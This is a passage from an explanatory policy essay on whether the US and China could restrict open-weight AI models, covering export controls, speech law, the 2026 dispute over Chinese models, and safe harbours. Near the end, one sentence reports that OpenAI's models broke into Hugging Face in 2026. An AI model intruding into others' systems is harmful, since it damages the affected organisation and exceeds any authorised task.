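American officials have talked most about the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that companies can't supply with American goods or technology without a licence. The list mainly restricts what those organisations can receive, and downloading a developer's public weights doesn't send the developer any technology. Axios nevertheless described listing a developer as effectively cutting off American access to its models.

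Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a developer. Their effect would depend on the model's licence. Sanctions could keep large American hosts from signing the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires, but GLM-5.2's MIT licence requires no such agreement.

The main statute behind such sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, doesn't let the president ban imports of "informational materials" such as books and films, whatever their format. Courts haven't settled whether weights qualify. Sharma thinks a true ban on downloads may not be lawful.

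The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers offer a closer precedent. In 2024 the department barred Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling its products or sending updates to American customers. The department didn't penalise people who kept using the software. But antivirus software soon becomes ineffective without updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without them.

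In 2025 the administration also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can guarantee the security of a model with a trillion parameters, so a cautious cloud company would probably have treated the order as a ban. A president would struggle to create a new right to sue without Congress.

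### Why does export law leave published material alone?

US export rules exclude most technology and software that is already public. A licence requirement can keep a foreign buyer from obtaining a secret, but it achieves little once anyone can download the same thing. The exclusion also lets scientists publish their work without asking the government.

The Biden administration kept to this principle in January 2025, when it first put model weights under export control. Its rule required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it didn't control open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. A developer could therefore need permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for the whole world. Once weights are public, a licence requirement can't keep them from anyone, because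 they are already available to everyone.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The control on closed weights remained in the regulations until the department removed it in November 2026.

The exclusion for published material has exceptions. Since 2020, people have needed a licence to post online certain files that a 3D printer can use to make key parts of a gun. Weights resemble these files because a machine uses them directly, so Commerce could try to write a similar exception for models with dangerous abilities. The gun-file rule is evidence that such an exception is possible, but weaker evidence that it would work, because copies of the files still circulate.

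Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one candidate, because the largest models need many chips. Unpublished weights are another, because a government can still require permission before their release. Neither control helps with a small model that someone already runs at home.

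According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because weights function mainly as instructions for machines. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a claim to protection as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity.

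Rozenshtein's distinction is more convincing for the weights themselves, because a programmer can read source code and disagree with the idea behind it, but nobody reads a trillion weights that way. The opposing argument also applies better to a chatbot than to a model that predicts protein shapes.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. That may not settle the matter, because they also describe a restriction on releasing open models as an administrative prior restraint. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require government permission before someone can publish. If officials rejected a developer's application, the developer could argue that they disliked what the model said about politics and used safety as an excuse.

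In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. These could resemble the protections the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965): a quick decision, the burden of proof on the censor, and access to prompt court review. A licensing system for weights would be easier to defend if it had a short deadline and a published standard than if officials could delay a release indefinitely.

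Foreign developers can't claim First Amendment rights for what they do abroad, but Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, relying on the government's concern about the data TikTok collected. The same reasoning could justify restrictions on DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China. It gives much less support to a ban on running DeepSeek's weights on an American company's computers, because running them there doesn't require sending data to China.

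### The American dispute of 2026

The Decoder reports that the Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open-source models as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked the rules. Supporters of restrictions regained influence after White House staff changes and the announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models.

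OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Critics, including David Sacks, said greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had no detailed safety standards for American models at the time.

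Within days, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were options. The administration still supported open weights in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that distinguishing covert distillation from open weights could let the administration punish Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models.

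Stopping distillation may not stop Chinese companies from publishing strong models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix faults. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by early August. Google and OpenAI signed after initially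 holding back. Many signatories had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers.

Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and he pointed out that such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret.

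Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to prepare.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Sacks and other critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The Next Web found an inconsistency: when the government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had argued that the order would achieve little because other models offered the same capability. The letter's signatories were now making much the same argument about open models.

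The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic can object to an order against one model and support tests that apply to every capable model without contradicting itself. The tests could still help Anthropic commercially, because an open-weight model is more likely to fail a test that first removes its safeguards, and its developer may have less revenue to pay for testing.

The August framework for reviewing new models did not cover open weights, and officials continued to discuss Chinese models separately. That month, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposed applying the same mandatory safety tests to Chinese models as to any others. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

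The Republican chairmen of the two House committees investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere published their report on 20 November. They called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. As Smalley reported, they recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. These recommendations stop well short of a general ban. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described the American government as choosing between a deal with China and stricter enforcement of its technology controls on chips and computing power.

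### What does Beijing want?

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source and openness, and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster sees an unresolved tension between these aims. China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to release. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because it already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might.

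AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports.

China's draft export restrictions would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. They could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. A developer could stay below the parameter threshold by training a smaller model for longer, so the capability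 criterion would probably matter more as models become more efficient.

China's draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a model through an app, website or API, whereas the US order of June treated access to a hosted model as an export. Chinese companies can still cut off this kind of access later, and leaving it out of the draft lets them keep earning money from foreign customers.

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that technology already public through open source or academic papers would be exempt from the proposed export controls. The exemption protects people who use existing models, but its effect on new ones is less clear. A developer might argue that uploading a model makes it exempt, and that reading would make the controls almost useless for open weights. The ministry also promised simpler licensing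 for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that it expects some developers to apply before they publish.

Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the proposal had not stopped the release of leading Chinese models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a reminder that Beijing can stop such releases when it chooses.

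### Countries that depend on the next release

For a country that builds on foreign models, not getting the next model is a greater threat than losing its current one. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what China's draft could mean for AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on. China has long supported open models, but the draft suggests this may change. A ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep it, but the model will gradually fall behind those that neighbouring countries use.

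Sharma compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build the network, without requiring the country to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain bargaining power. Switching is easier with open weights than with telephone equipment. Developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have deliberately used both American and Chinese base models.

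American supply isn't fully dependable either. In January 2025 the US government limited the computing power that many countries could buy, then abandoned the limits in May. Later that year, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country in that position has good reason to keep copies of both American and Chinese models, even if it mostly uses one or the other.

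The House chairmen also base their warning about the cost of abandoning Chinese models on experience with telephone networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Sharma thinks dependence on Chinese models is still shallow, because a ministry could retrain on an American model within months. That dependence could deepen if engineers and software tools become tied to one family of models.

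### Would a ban only move the problem elsewhere?

Amodei objected to banning Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Law-abiding companies would stop using the models, but a criminal with a copy could keep using them. Holding hosts liable could even make misuse harder to detect. If American inference providers dropped Chinese models, some customers would switch to foreign providers or run the models on their own chips, where nobody answerable to American authorities would see their requests.

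A ban would also make some defensive work harder. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own hardware to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, according to Uren. Under a broad ban on Chinese models, it would have needed another open model or special permission from an American provider.

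The argument applies to a ban meant to prevent crime, but not to one meant to reduce dependence on Chinese models. The House chairmen were concerned about ordinary American businesses using the technology. Most of those businesses would obey a ban, so it could reduce dependence even if every criminal ignored it. The government would still have to show that the gain in security justified the higher costs and the loss to researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

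### How much delay could restrictions buy?

A country that stops its own developers from publishing achieves little if better models keep coming from abroad. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on Raschka's general index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An American ban on publishing would therefore not have changed the best open model available. If Chinese developers had published nothing, and nobody else had beaten Ergo, the difference would have been:

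177 − 93 = 84 days

Restrictions in both countries would cause a much longer delay, because both of those models would drop out of the comparison. Developers elsewhere could still publish weights, but they would have further to catch up. China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, but neither is an agreement to withhold weights. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it would be in China's interest too.

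Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if he is right, a delay can prevent harm while it lasts. Suppose that publishing a particular model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack. An 84-day delay would then avoid about:

1% × 84 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.23%

The delay reduces risk only slightly, but that could be worthwhile if an attack might kill many people. It is more useful if someone spends the time preparing defenses. Software companies can fix flaws and get updates to users in 84 days, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer. The delay also makes researchers and small companies wait for the model. A government would have a better case for delaying a model that is unusually good at biology than one that is slightly better at everything.

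### Could a safe harbour reward careful release?

Governments can also reward developers who take precautions before they publish. One way is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. American copyright law has one for online services that remove pirated files when the copyright owner complains. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 offered a defence against some injury lawsuits to AI developers with certification from private standards bodies.

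A safe harbour for open weights could protect developers from liability if they filtered dangerous material from the training data, tested the model by fine-tuning it for harmful uses, and reported the results. This would be easier to square with the First Amendment than a licensing requirement, because developers who didn't meet the conditions could still publish.

A safe harbour from lawsuits is only valuable to a developer that expects to be sued. American law on modified models is still uncertain, and a Chinese company with little business in the United States has less to fear from it. A safe harbour would therefore need clear liability rules to be effective. It could also leave victims without compensation if a careful developer's model caused harm, unless the law required insurance. The conditions for protection would need regular revision, because a test that was demanding in 2026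 might miss the dangers of a model released two years later.

The idea may work better for inference providers, which American courts can reach more easily than a developer abroad. Congress could make providers liable for some misuse but protect those that test and monitor the models they offer. A provider would then have a reason to keep offering Kimi K3 under supervision instead of dropping it, so fewer customers would move to less careful companies. The same conditions could apply to American and Chinese models. A foreign provider could ignore the rule unless it wanted American customers.
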